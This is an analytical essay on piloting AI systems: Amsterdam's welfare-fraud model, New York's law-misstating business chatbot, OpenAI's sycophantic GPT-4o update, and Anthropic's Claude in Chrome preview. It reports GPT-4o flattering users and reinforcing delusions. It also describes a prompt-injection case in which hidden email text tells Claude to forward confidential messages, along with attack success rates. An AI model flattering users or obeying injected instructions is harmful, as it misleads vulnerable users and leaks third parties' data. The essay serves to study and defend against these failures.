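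| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice has a price, which follows from simple arithmetic:

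$$\frac{\text{wrong flags}}{\text{applicants}}=\frac{\text{flags}}{\text{applicants}}\times\frac{\text{wrong flags}}{\text{flags}}$$

If the city makes the left-hand side equal for both groups but the model still flags non-Dutch applicants more often, then a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants must be wrong. Lighthouse notes that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable whenever the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating.

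### A test without consequences

Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, but their findings did not affect the applicants. The city could therefore look for mistakes before they affected anyone, as the hidden alerts allowed in the Nairobi clinics.

The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as Westerners. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also checked its caseworkers and found the opposite bias: they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

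The team then *reweighted* the training data, making some examples count for more than others. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave Westerners more weight and non-Westerners less. Among those who had not, it did the reverse. This made problems less common among non-Western applicants in the training data than in the old files, which weakened any link the model had learned between their typical circumstances and a bad application.

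In a retest, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the team had not tried to correct any other gap. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants on average could still hide unfair treatment of some groups of migrants, such as women.

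In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Before using it to screen live applications, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on the pilot, that Smart Check chose cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

### The welfare recipients' objection

Amsterdam's Participation Council advised on welfare policy and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" recalls Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

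In March 2022, after further meetings, the council told the city to stop. According to the city's own history of the project, hosted on openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the project disproportionate because it estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

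In response, the city removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, reduced the number of model inputs and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. Then it went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

The city's history describes this as participation playing "a crucial role", which overstates the council's influence. The council had asked for an end to the project but got an improved version. Its members represented the people who would bear the risk, but they could only influence the pilot, not refuse it. Amsterdam's elected councillors had even less say at this stage because they heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

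### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot began in April according to the city and in June according to Lighthouse, and both say it had ended by the end of August. A flag could now lead to a real investigation. According to the register entry, one employee first checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. A wrong score could not by itself deny anyone money, but it could still lead to questions about a family's bank account.

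Lighthouse reports that investigations increased, although the aim had been to reduce them, and that they were barely more likely than before to find a problem. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners to be. Lighthouse also found that parents fared worse than people without children, a disparity the city had not checked for.

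According to the city's history, the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer wrong flags, and the test for bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's account, because if the city investigated more people and was right about as often, it must have investigated more people needlessly. Lighthouse has the stronger case because it published its method and data, while the city's summary gives no figures.

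Neither account relies on a good comparison group. The MIT Technology Review story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applicants. The register entry fits Lighthouse's version better, since it describes staff checking the model's flags rather than flagging applications themselves.

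The extra investigations probably happened because half the cases in the model's training data were bad, and a model trained on such data tends to flag too many ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the 0.56 threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 120 people, and equal numbers of men and women had applied, a 22% gap would mean about 66 women and 54 men. Chance alone produces a difference of 12 or more in roughly a quarter to a third of such samples. Even with 240 wrong flags, a 22% gap would not be strong evidence of bias. Lighthouse calls the difference between Dutch and immigrant applicants substantial, so that difference may be real. The 1,600 applications were enough to show that the reweighted model had not performed as promised, but probably too few to measure how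 unfair it was to each group.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the project. The city had required that the model not discriminate, even unintentionally, and could not say with certainty that it met this condition. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months of testing. The council backed the alderman the following April. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

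Two parts of this arrangement protected applicants. The pilot had an end date, so the model was out of use while officials argued about the results, and someone would have had to approve turning it back on. The city also had to show that the model was fair, so an unclear result counted against using it.

A rule this strict can also keep a worse process in place. A trial of 1,600 people can't prove that a model doesn't discriminate, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to a process it had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than staff.

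Their complaint is weaker because, on Lighthouse's figures, Smart Check was no better at choosing cases. Applicants therefore probably lost little when it ended. The city could also have given the team its 12 months without putting anyone at risk, by going back to scoring applications without acting on the scores.

Berkers is right that the caseworkers' bias remained. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government, conceded that it could not prevent bias altogether, because everyone has some. It planned to add randomly chosen checks to the ones that staff make on suspicion. This is sensible, since an office that investigates only the people it suspects can't learn how many errors it misses among the rest, but it also means investigating people nobody suspects. The city also promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but had postponed it several times by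 the time the investigation came out in 2025.

### New York's chatbot

New York's mayor, Eric Adams, launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023. It used Microsoft's AI service to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. The launch was a pilot, but the city promised "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*.

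The following March, reporters tested the chatbot and published the results in The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could turn tenants away because of their source of income, both of which are illegal. It also said shops could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. A housing policy expert called it "dangerously inaccurate" at its worst.

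Some of the chatbot's answers were correct, which may have made the wrong ones more convincing. Futurism points out that the chatbot told employers they could take tips, but also correctly explained how they had to report tips to the authorities.

The city left the chatbot up. Its technology office told Engadget that the chatbot was a "clearly marked pilot beta product" and that the site encouraged users to double-check the answers. A beta product is one that people can use before it is finished. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), Adams argued that the chatbot had to be used in the real world to improve. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to leave it up "reckless and irresponsible" in comments that the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon, also published.

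The city did strengthen the warning, telling users not to treat the answers as "legal or professional advice", according to THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom that worked with The Markup. The city later required visitors to accept the chatbot's limitations before asking a question. It also corrected some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

In December 2025 the New York City Comptroller (2025), who audits the city's agencies, found that the chatbot still performed poorly, giving inconsistent responses and failing to answer basic questions about city services. The audit covered the whole MyCity platform, on which the city had spent more than $100 million. The chatbot accounted for a small part of that spending, and its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

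New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the chatbot after taking office in January 2026. He had a $12 billion budget gap to close and named the "functionally unusable" chatbot as a possible saving. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that someone on his transition team had read the 2024 stories and suggested cutting the chatbot. By 4 February it was gone, and a notice on its page said that the "beta test has ended".

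### A pilot without an end

New York called its chatbot a pilot, but in practice the city fully deployed it with a warning attached. Anyone with an internet connection could use it, and it ran for more than two years. Amsterdam, by contrast, ran its model on incoming applications for a few months.

Adams's defence would have made sense for a real pilot, in which somebody checks the answers. In New York, journalists were the first to check the chatbot's answers, and readers then continued by sending it their own questions. Amsterdam decided what to measure before its pilot began, and its own staff reported the results that ended the project.

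New York could also have taken its chatbot down in an afternoon in March 2024 and restored it once officials had tested its answers on wages and housing. But it had not committed to doing so after a given number or kind of wrong answers. The chatbot would stay up unless the city decided to remove it, and removing it meant that the mayor would have to admit a failure. In Amsterdam, the pilot would stop unless the city decided to continue it.

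Neither city did much for people already affected by its system's errors. An Amsterdam applicant who was wrongly flagged could still receive the benefit, but nothing could undo the delay or the intrusion. The applicant could complain, and under the procedure described in the 2024 letter, the complaints team makes contact within five working days. But nobody can tell from a single investigation that a model is flagging too many women. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people. Since 2020 it had recorded only four whose description included the word "discrimination", so complaints were unlikely to reveal a bias that took statistical analysis to find.

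A New York business that broke the law on the chatbot's advice would have had to explain why it ignored the warning. Whether a city is legally responsible for such advice is a separate question. In practice, the warning shifted the job of catching mistakes from the city to business owners, who used the chatbot because they didn't know the rules.

### What "beta" means to a waiter

The shopkeeper could at least read the warning, unlike a waiter whose employer asked the chatbot about tips, or a tenant whom a landlord turned away because she paid her rent with a housing voucher. The waiter and the tenant probably never knew that anyone had asked. The label can help them only by making the employer or landlord more careful. If one employer in ten gets a wrong answer and the warning persuades half of those misinformed to check it, one in twenty of all employers is still misinformed.

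Half may be too high for questions like these. Many of the errors that The Markup found favoured the person asking at somebody else's expense. An employer who is told he may keep some of the tips gains money by believing it, and a landlord who is told she may refuse vouchers avoids some paperwork. Both have less reason to check the answer than an employer who is wrongly told to pay staff more.

These errors are also unlikely to come to light. A shopkeeper who is fined may trace the fine to the chatbot and complain, but a waiter who loses part of his tips sees only that his pay is smaller. If he suspects something and checks the city's website, he may get the same wrong answer as his boss. The law is on his side, but he would need to know that and be willing to confront his employer. The Markup's tests show what the chatbot told people, but not how many workers lost money as a result.

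Applicants in Amsterdam were in a similar position, since the model screened every application and the public notice was in a register that few of them can have read. But the end date and the test for bias protected them whether or not they had heard of Smart Check. New York could have protected workers and tenants by having officials test the chatbot's answers on labour and housing law before launch, or by having it send users straight to the official page whenever a mistake would harm someone else. The city later seems to have taken a step in that direction by narrowing the range of questions, which probably did more to protect the waiter than any wording of the disclaimer.

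## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: a small trial that missed the harm

New York left journalists to check its chatbot's answers, but OpenAI tested its April 2025 update of GPT-4o in several ways before release, including on real users, who liked it. The update still made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

AI researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model praises its users or agrees with them whether or not they are right. OpenAI first explained the episode on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In his blog post *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed OpenAI's second one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second account, describes how the company trained and tested the update and why it released it.

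### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them using several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

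### The checks before release

The first checks were *offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared questions without live users. They covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the update generally did well. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

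OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch. These mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model, and checked its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Flattery can hurt a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI tested for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but mainly to track overall progress.

Expert testers then talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

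Employees gave the New York Times a stronger version than OpenAI's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. It reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that the update went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users with over-the-top language. Staff created a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. The employees spoke after the failure, so hindsight may have shaped their recollections, but the Slack channel is a specific detail that OpenAI's account leaves out.

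OpenAI's last check was an *A/B test*, in which a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers people preferred when they saw two side by side, and how much they used ChatGPT. Of the several candidate versions it tested, one known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

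Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the vibe check came after the A/B test. If they are right, the experts were objecting to a version that had already done better in the A/B test. Whichever came first, OpenAI had both results when it decided to release the update, and it gave more weight to users' preferences than to the experts' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, as Fortune reported, chief executive Sam Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying users.

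### Why a larger test would have failed too

The A/B test missed the sycophancy mainly because OpenAI was measuring approval and use, both of which flattery raises. Small trials tend to miss rare harms, but sycophancy was common enough for users to notice it within a weekend, so the people in the test had very probably received plenty of it.

The improvement that an A/B test records can be split into three parts:

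$$\text{measured gain}=\text{gain from better answers}+\text{gain from flattery}+\text{chance error}$$

Adding users reduces only the chance error. If flattery alone raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 70% to 72%, the gap would be about three times the typical chance error with 10,000 ratings for each version, which is already fairly convincing, and about 31 times with a million. The larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

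The size of a trial does matter for detecting the most serious outcomes. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though that estimate came after it had replaced GPT-4o as the default. At that rate, a test of 10,000 people would include about seven such users. But someone whose delusions the chatbot encourages may rate it highly and return every day, in which case the test would count that person as satisfied.

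OpenAI had some reason to distrust usage as a measure. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Troubled people may simply use chatbots more, but even then, rising daily use is poor evidence that users are doing well.

An A/B test also compares a new version only with the current one. If each version flatters users slightly more than the last, every test can show a small gain while flattery increases greatly overall. Altman called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. These included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

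After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would do less for users who stay satisfied while the chatbot misleads them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe effects that lasted for weeks or months.

A developer can instead measure the behaviour itself by giving the model conversations in which the user is wrong and counting how often it agrees. This needs no live users. However, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested simple ways of making models defer less to users, such as instructions against sycophancy, and found that these also made the models less likely to accept well-supported information from other sources. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for leading models and 0.90 for downloadable models). A developer that counts only how often a model gives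 in could therefore end up with a model that also resists good evidence, so the test also needs cases in which the model should change its answer.

### Bing and long conversations

Microsoft had found a different gap between testing and use in February 2023, when it began previewing a Bing search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In long conversations, the chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

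Even a thousand testers will not find a problem like Bing's if each asks the chatbot two questions and leaves, because finding it depends on how many long conversations the test includes. A few dozen testers who held long conversations could have found it, whereas GPT-4o's flattery often showed in a single reply.

The lesson still applied to ChatGPT two years later. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead novices, notes that researchers mostly test for sycophancy with single questions and answers, which do not reflect how people work through problems with a chatbot.

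### Who could have been hurt

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and GPT-4o was their default model. Many of them found the update merely annoying. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. But someone with savings and a real business plan might have taken such praise seriously.

The danger was greater for people who were already unwell. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI wrote that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. Anger and impulsive decisions can also affect people outside the conversation, such as the user's partner, children or colleagues.

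Nobody has published a count of the people this update harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people went to hospital and three died. Those cases cover a much longer period than the few days HH was in use, and at least one of the people who died had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March. A later article, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report and counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. It notes that the reported links do not establish that chatbot use caused any particular death.

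The quick withdrawal reduced people's exposure to the worst version. But OpenAI went back to an earlier version, GG, which its chief executive had described as too flattering. The company did not make a clearly less validating model the default until it released GPT-5 in August.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could give feedback before release. It committed to improving its tests, giving more weight to expert judgement, and announcing even subtle updates and explaining their known limitations.

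OpenAI's most visible progress has been in testing. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added measures of emotional reliance and mental health to its published safety evaluations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public set of tests that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

Outside evidence suggests that newer models behave better. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce could access the older models only through APIs, so ChatGPT users may have had a somewhat different experience. Unlike an A/B test, a simulation can detect bad answers without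 giving them to real people in crisis.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has blocked a launch over personality. Its *Model Release Notes* list only what the company released, so a cancelled version would not appear. They record that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI responded quickly, but users had already received the model.

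The notes for May 2025 to August 2026 mention no opt-in alpha phase, though OpenAI may have run one without recording it there. OpenAI chose a "small group of trusted partners" to preview GPT-5.6 in June 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). Selected partners can't represent the range of people who confide in a chatbot.

OpenAI now announces many small changes of tone, but it has kept its promise about limitations unevenly. Two entries in its notes from June 2025 list known faults, while the 2026 entries on tone and style list none. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the settings that control how long one model thinks before it answers, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It accidentally lowered a third. The notes have no entry for that day, and OpenAI explained the changes only in the entry for 4 February, when it reversed the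 mistake.

OpenAI also remained under pressure from users to return to the old behaviour. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained about losing a familiar personality, and OpenAI quickly brought the older model back for paying customers, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

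### Testers who do not know they are testing

An alpha phase would have changed who bore the risk as well as what OpenAI learned. Volunteers know that the model is new and that odd behaviour may be a fault, but ordinary users in an A/B test or a gradual rollout get no such warning. If ChatGPT suddenly calls a user's theory of physics brilliant, he may credit the theory rather than a change in the model.

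Even after the full release, users had little information about what had changed. OpenAI's 25 April note mentioned improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and maths. The company later admitted that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not explained the changes well enough. People worked out what had happened partly by posting their conversations and finding that strangers were getting the same praise. The few users in the earlier test had much less chance of finding others who had seen the same behaviour.

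Volunteers are imperfect test subjects, because probably few people who sign up to try new software are in the middle of a crisis. They can also become attached to a system even when they know they are testing it. In 2024 OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, and when the testing ended some of them told it, "I'll miss you." But they had agreed to take part and knew the voice was on trial, so they could at least report their attachment as a finding.

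## Claude for Chrome: a preview for 1,000 volunteers

Unlike the ChatGPT users in OpenAI's A/B test, the first users of Claude for Chrome knew they were testing it. They had joined a waiting list, and Anthropic had told them what could go wrong. Anthropic opened the preview on 26 August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. The browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. It works inside accounts the user has already logged in to, which usually hold other people's messages and files as well.

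### How a web page can give orders

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as a single stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should follow. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone puts instructions into a page, an email or a document, often where a person won't see them, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user.

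In an example Anthropic gave in November 2025, a user asks Claude to read their recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like an enquiry from a supplier but contains invisible text telling Claude to forward confidential messages to an outside address. If Claude obeys, it forwards the messages and then drafts the replies, so the user gets what they asked for and has no reason to suspect anything.

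Unlike a phishing email, this attack only has to fool the model, not a person. Browsing makes the problem worse because any page, advertisement or embedded document could carry hostile instructions, and because a misled agent can do so many things in a browser. Browsers normally stop one website from reading what another displays, but an agent that can read both can carry information from one to the other.

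### Permissions and warnings

Volunteers could grant or withdraw Claude's access to each website. Claude asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data, though volunteers could choose an experimental autonomous mode that kept only some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the company also blocked Claude from sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated content. It had begun testing classifiers, programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

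Anthropic wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers were not used for anything safety-critical or sensitive. It advised them to start with sites they trusted, keep in mind what Claude could see, and avoid sites with financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information.

### What an 11% success rate means

Before the preview, Anthropic attacked the extension with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude followed instructions in a fake security email and deleted the user's emails without checking. With the safeguards, Claude recognised that email as probable phishing, and the overall success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types that only work in browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

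About one attack in nine therefore still worked when the volunteers started. Suppose that one of them came across ten hostile pages, and that each attack had an 11.2% chance of success regardless of what happened with the others. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1-(1-0.112)^{10}\approx 0.695,$$

or just under 70%. Without the new safeguards it would have been about 93%.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If all ten pages used the same trick, Claude might fall for all of them or none, and the chance of at least one success would stay close to 11%. Evidence from a later model suggests that the actual risk falls between these two cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance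 of at least one success would be 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, so assuming independence gave a nearly correct estimate for ten attempts but one that was far too high for 100.

Anthropic ran its tests in autonomous mode, so a volunteer who left the confirmations on had an extra chance to stop an attack. The 11.2% attack success rate also applies only to pages that contain a prompt injection. Someone might visit a thousand ordinary websites without encountering one, so volunteers could not calculate their own risk from that rate without knowing how common hostile pages are.

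### From 1,000 users to every paying customer

The cap of 1,000 lasted three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), the company expanded the preview to 10,000 Max subscribers on 16 September and to everyone still on the waiting list on 29 September. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to customers on all paid plans on 18 December.

Claude also needed less supervision at each step. In September it became able to keep working while the user looked at another tab, and to notify the user when it needed permission. In November Anthropic added scheduled tasks and a mode in which the user approves a plan once and Claude carries it out without asking again. The first 1,000 people had mostly tested a product they were expected to watch while it worked. Anthropic's notes on the two September expansions list new features but no new safeguards.

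Anthropic published new test results with the November expansion. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. In August 2026, when the company declared the extension generally available, it published results from a harder test that used attacks by professional *red-teamers*, people hired to break a system. The table tracks the company's main figures.

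| Published | Model and safeguards | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Preview, without new safeguards | 123 prepared cases | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | Preview, with new safeguards | 123 prepared cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, safeguards from the preview's launch | Automated attacker | 7.6% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | Automated attacker | 1.4% |
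| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Professional red-teamers' attacks | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5, current safeguards | Professional red-teamers' attacks | 0% |

The 11.2% and 1.4% attack success rates come from different tests, so the drop between them does not show steady progress. The launch safeguards did worse when the attacks improved. In August 2025 they stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but against the November attacker they lowered the success rate on an older model, Sonnet 4, only from 13.8% to 10.7%. The improved safeguards lowered it to 2.0%.

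The same thing happened to the improved safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards from November 2025. Anthropic had offered Opus 4.5 to all Max subscribers based on the 1.4% figure, while noting that even 1% was a meaningful risk. Those customers were probably much less safe against a skilled attacker than the 1.4% figure suggested.

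The latest models resist attacks considerably better. No attack in the 2026 test succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with current safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in what Anthropic calls low-severity scenarios. All three models also resisted every attack in the test Anthropic had developed for the preview, even without the added safeguards, so the company retired that test.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful prompt injections against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is an independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% by the rule of three. Gray Swan's more general test gave a similar figure, 2.0% after 15 attempts. Real attackers will also invent untested methods. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

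### What the volunteers contributed

Anthropic argued that it needed the preview because internal tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the attacks they face in practice. It expected to find real examples of unsafe behaviour and train its models and classifiers on them. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, Anthropic referred readers to a safety post for "learnings from the pilot".

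That post doesn't attribute any finding to the volunteers. Anthropic describes training Claude on simulated web pages, improving its classifiers and having security researchers look for weaknesses. All the attack success rates come from the company's own automated attacker. The post mentions no attacks on volunteers, which could mean there were none, nobody noticed them or Anthropic chose not to report them.

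By August 2026, Anthropic was training its models on a library of attacks that came partly from "real-world monitoring" and partly from automated attackers and outside red-teamers. It didn't say how many came from each source. By then it was monitoring customers on every paid plan, so the first 1,000 volunteers can be credited with only part of what monitoring found. Anthropic's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, still asks users to report unusual behaviour because this helps the company catch new attacks. The best-documented result of user feedback is the extension's connection to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the company introduced in December 2025 and called its most requested addition.

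A preview this small was never likely to meet many attackers. Criminals gain little from planting traps for 1,000 people, and these 1,000 had advice to stay on sites they trusted. The number of successful attacks depends on three things:

$$\text{successful attacks}=\text{users}\times\text{hostile pages per user}\times\text{success rate}$$

If one volunteer in a hundred met a hostile page, the preview would have produced about one successful attack at the 11.2% rate. If the extension had a million users and one in ten met a hostile page, about 1,400 attacks would succeed even at a 1.4% rate. The user count and exposure rates are invented, but they show why a preview with few successful attacks is weak evidence about a wider release. Attackers target products with many users, so attacks become more common as a release grows, whereas the rate of software faults stays about the same.

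Anthropic was therefore right to rely mainly on paid attackers. The preview was better suited to showing how people use such a tool, including which permissions they grant and how closely they watch it. Anthropic said it would design its permission controls around what it learned, but its November post does not include how often volunteers approved a request without reading it.

### Comet, a browser agent with a wider release

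Perplexity, an AI search company, opened its Comet browser in July 2025 to all subscribers on its most expensive plan. In August the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack Comet's agent. TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches a Claude AI agent that lives in Chrome* reports the finding and Perplexity's reply that it had fixed the vulnerability. In October Perplexity let anyone download the browser free.

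Both products were vulnerable to the same kind of attack that month. Anthropic had found successful attacks on its own product and published their success rate, but had only halved that rate before the preview began. Comet's users learned of their risk from a competitor, after they had started using the browser. Anthropic's volunteers were better informed, and the cap of 1,000 limited how many people were exposed while the company worked on the problem.

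One advantage of Comet's wider release was that outsiders could examine it. Brave had the skill and a commercial motive to look for faults, and a waiting list would have made them harder to find. Developers can get some of the same benefit by inviting outside security researchers into a small preview.

The comparison can't show that the cap prevented any harm, because there is no count of real victims for either product. The cap may also have sent some people to a less protected product. Someone who couldn't get Claude's browser agent in September 2025 could use Comet instead, much as people who wanted the full GPT-2 could download the students' copy.

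### The people in the inbox

Willison (2025) doubts that the volunteers' agreement to bear the preview's risks meant much. He called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these security risks. The changing test results support his view, since Anthropic's own measurements depended heavily on which attacks it tried.

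The claim is weaker still because much of the data at risk belonged to people other than the volunteers. A self-employed accountant might join the preview, stay away from her bank's website as advised, and ask Claude to sort her email, which includes her clients' tax records and copies of their passports. If a hostile email persuades Claude to forward those, she loses business, and her clients may become victims of identity fraud. Claude asks only her for confirmation, so this step can't protect her clients if she clicks "yes" too quickly.

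*Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's current guide, warns that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in and may see private information "belonging to you or others". It strongly advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites that contain other people's personal information.

Anyone who followed that advice strictly would have to avoid much of what the extension is for. They could hardly use it for email, since inboxes contain other people's personal information. Yet Anthropic's August announcement said its own staff used Claude to draft email replies and schedule meetings, and in September the company advertised that Claude had become better at using Gmail, Google Calendar and the workplace messaging service Slack.

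Employers had little say either. The preview was for individual subscribers, so an employee could connect Claude to a work account without telling anyone. A company could block browser extensions on its own computers, but Anthropic gave administrators no way to switch Claude's extension off or limit it to approved sites until December 2025, when it made the extension available on its plans for organisations.

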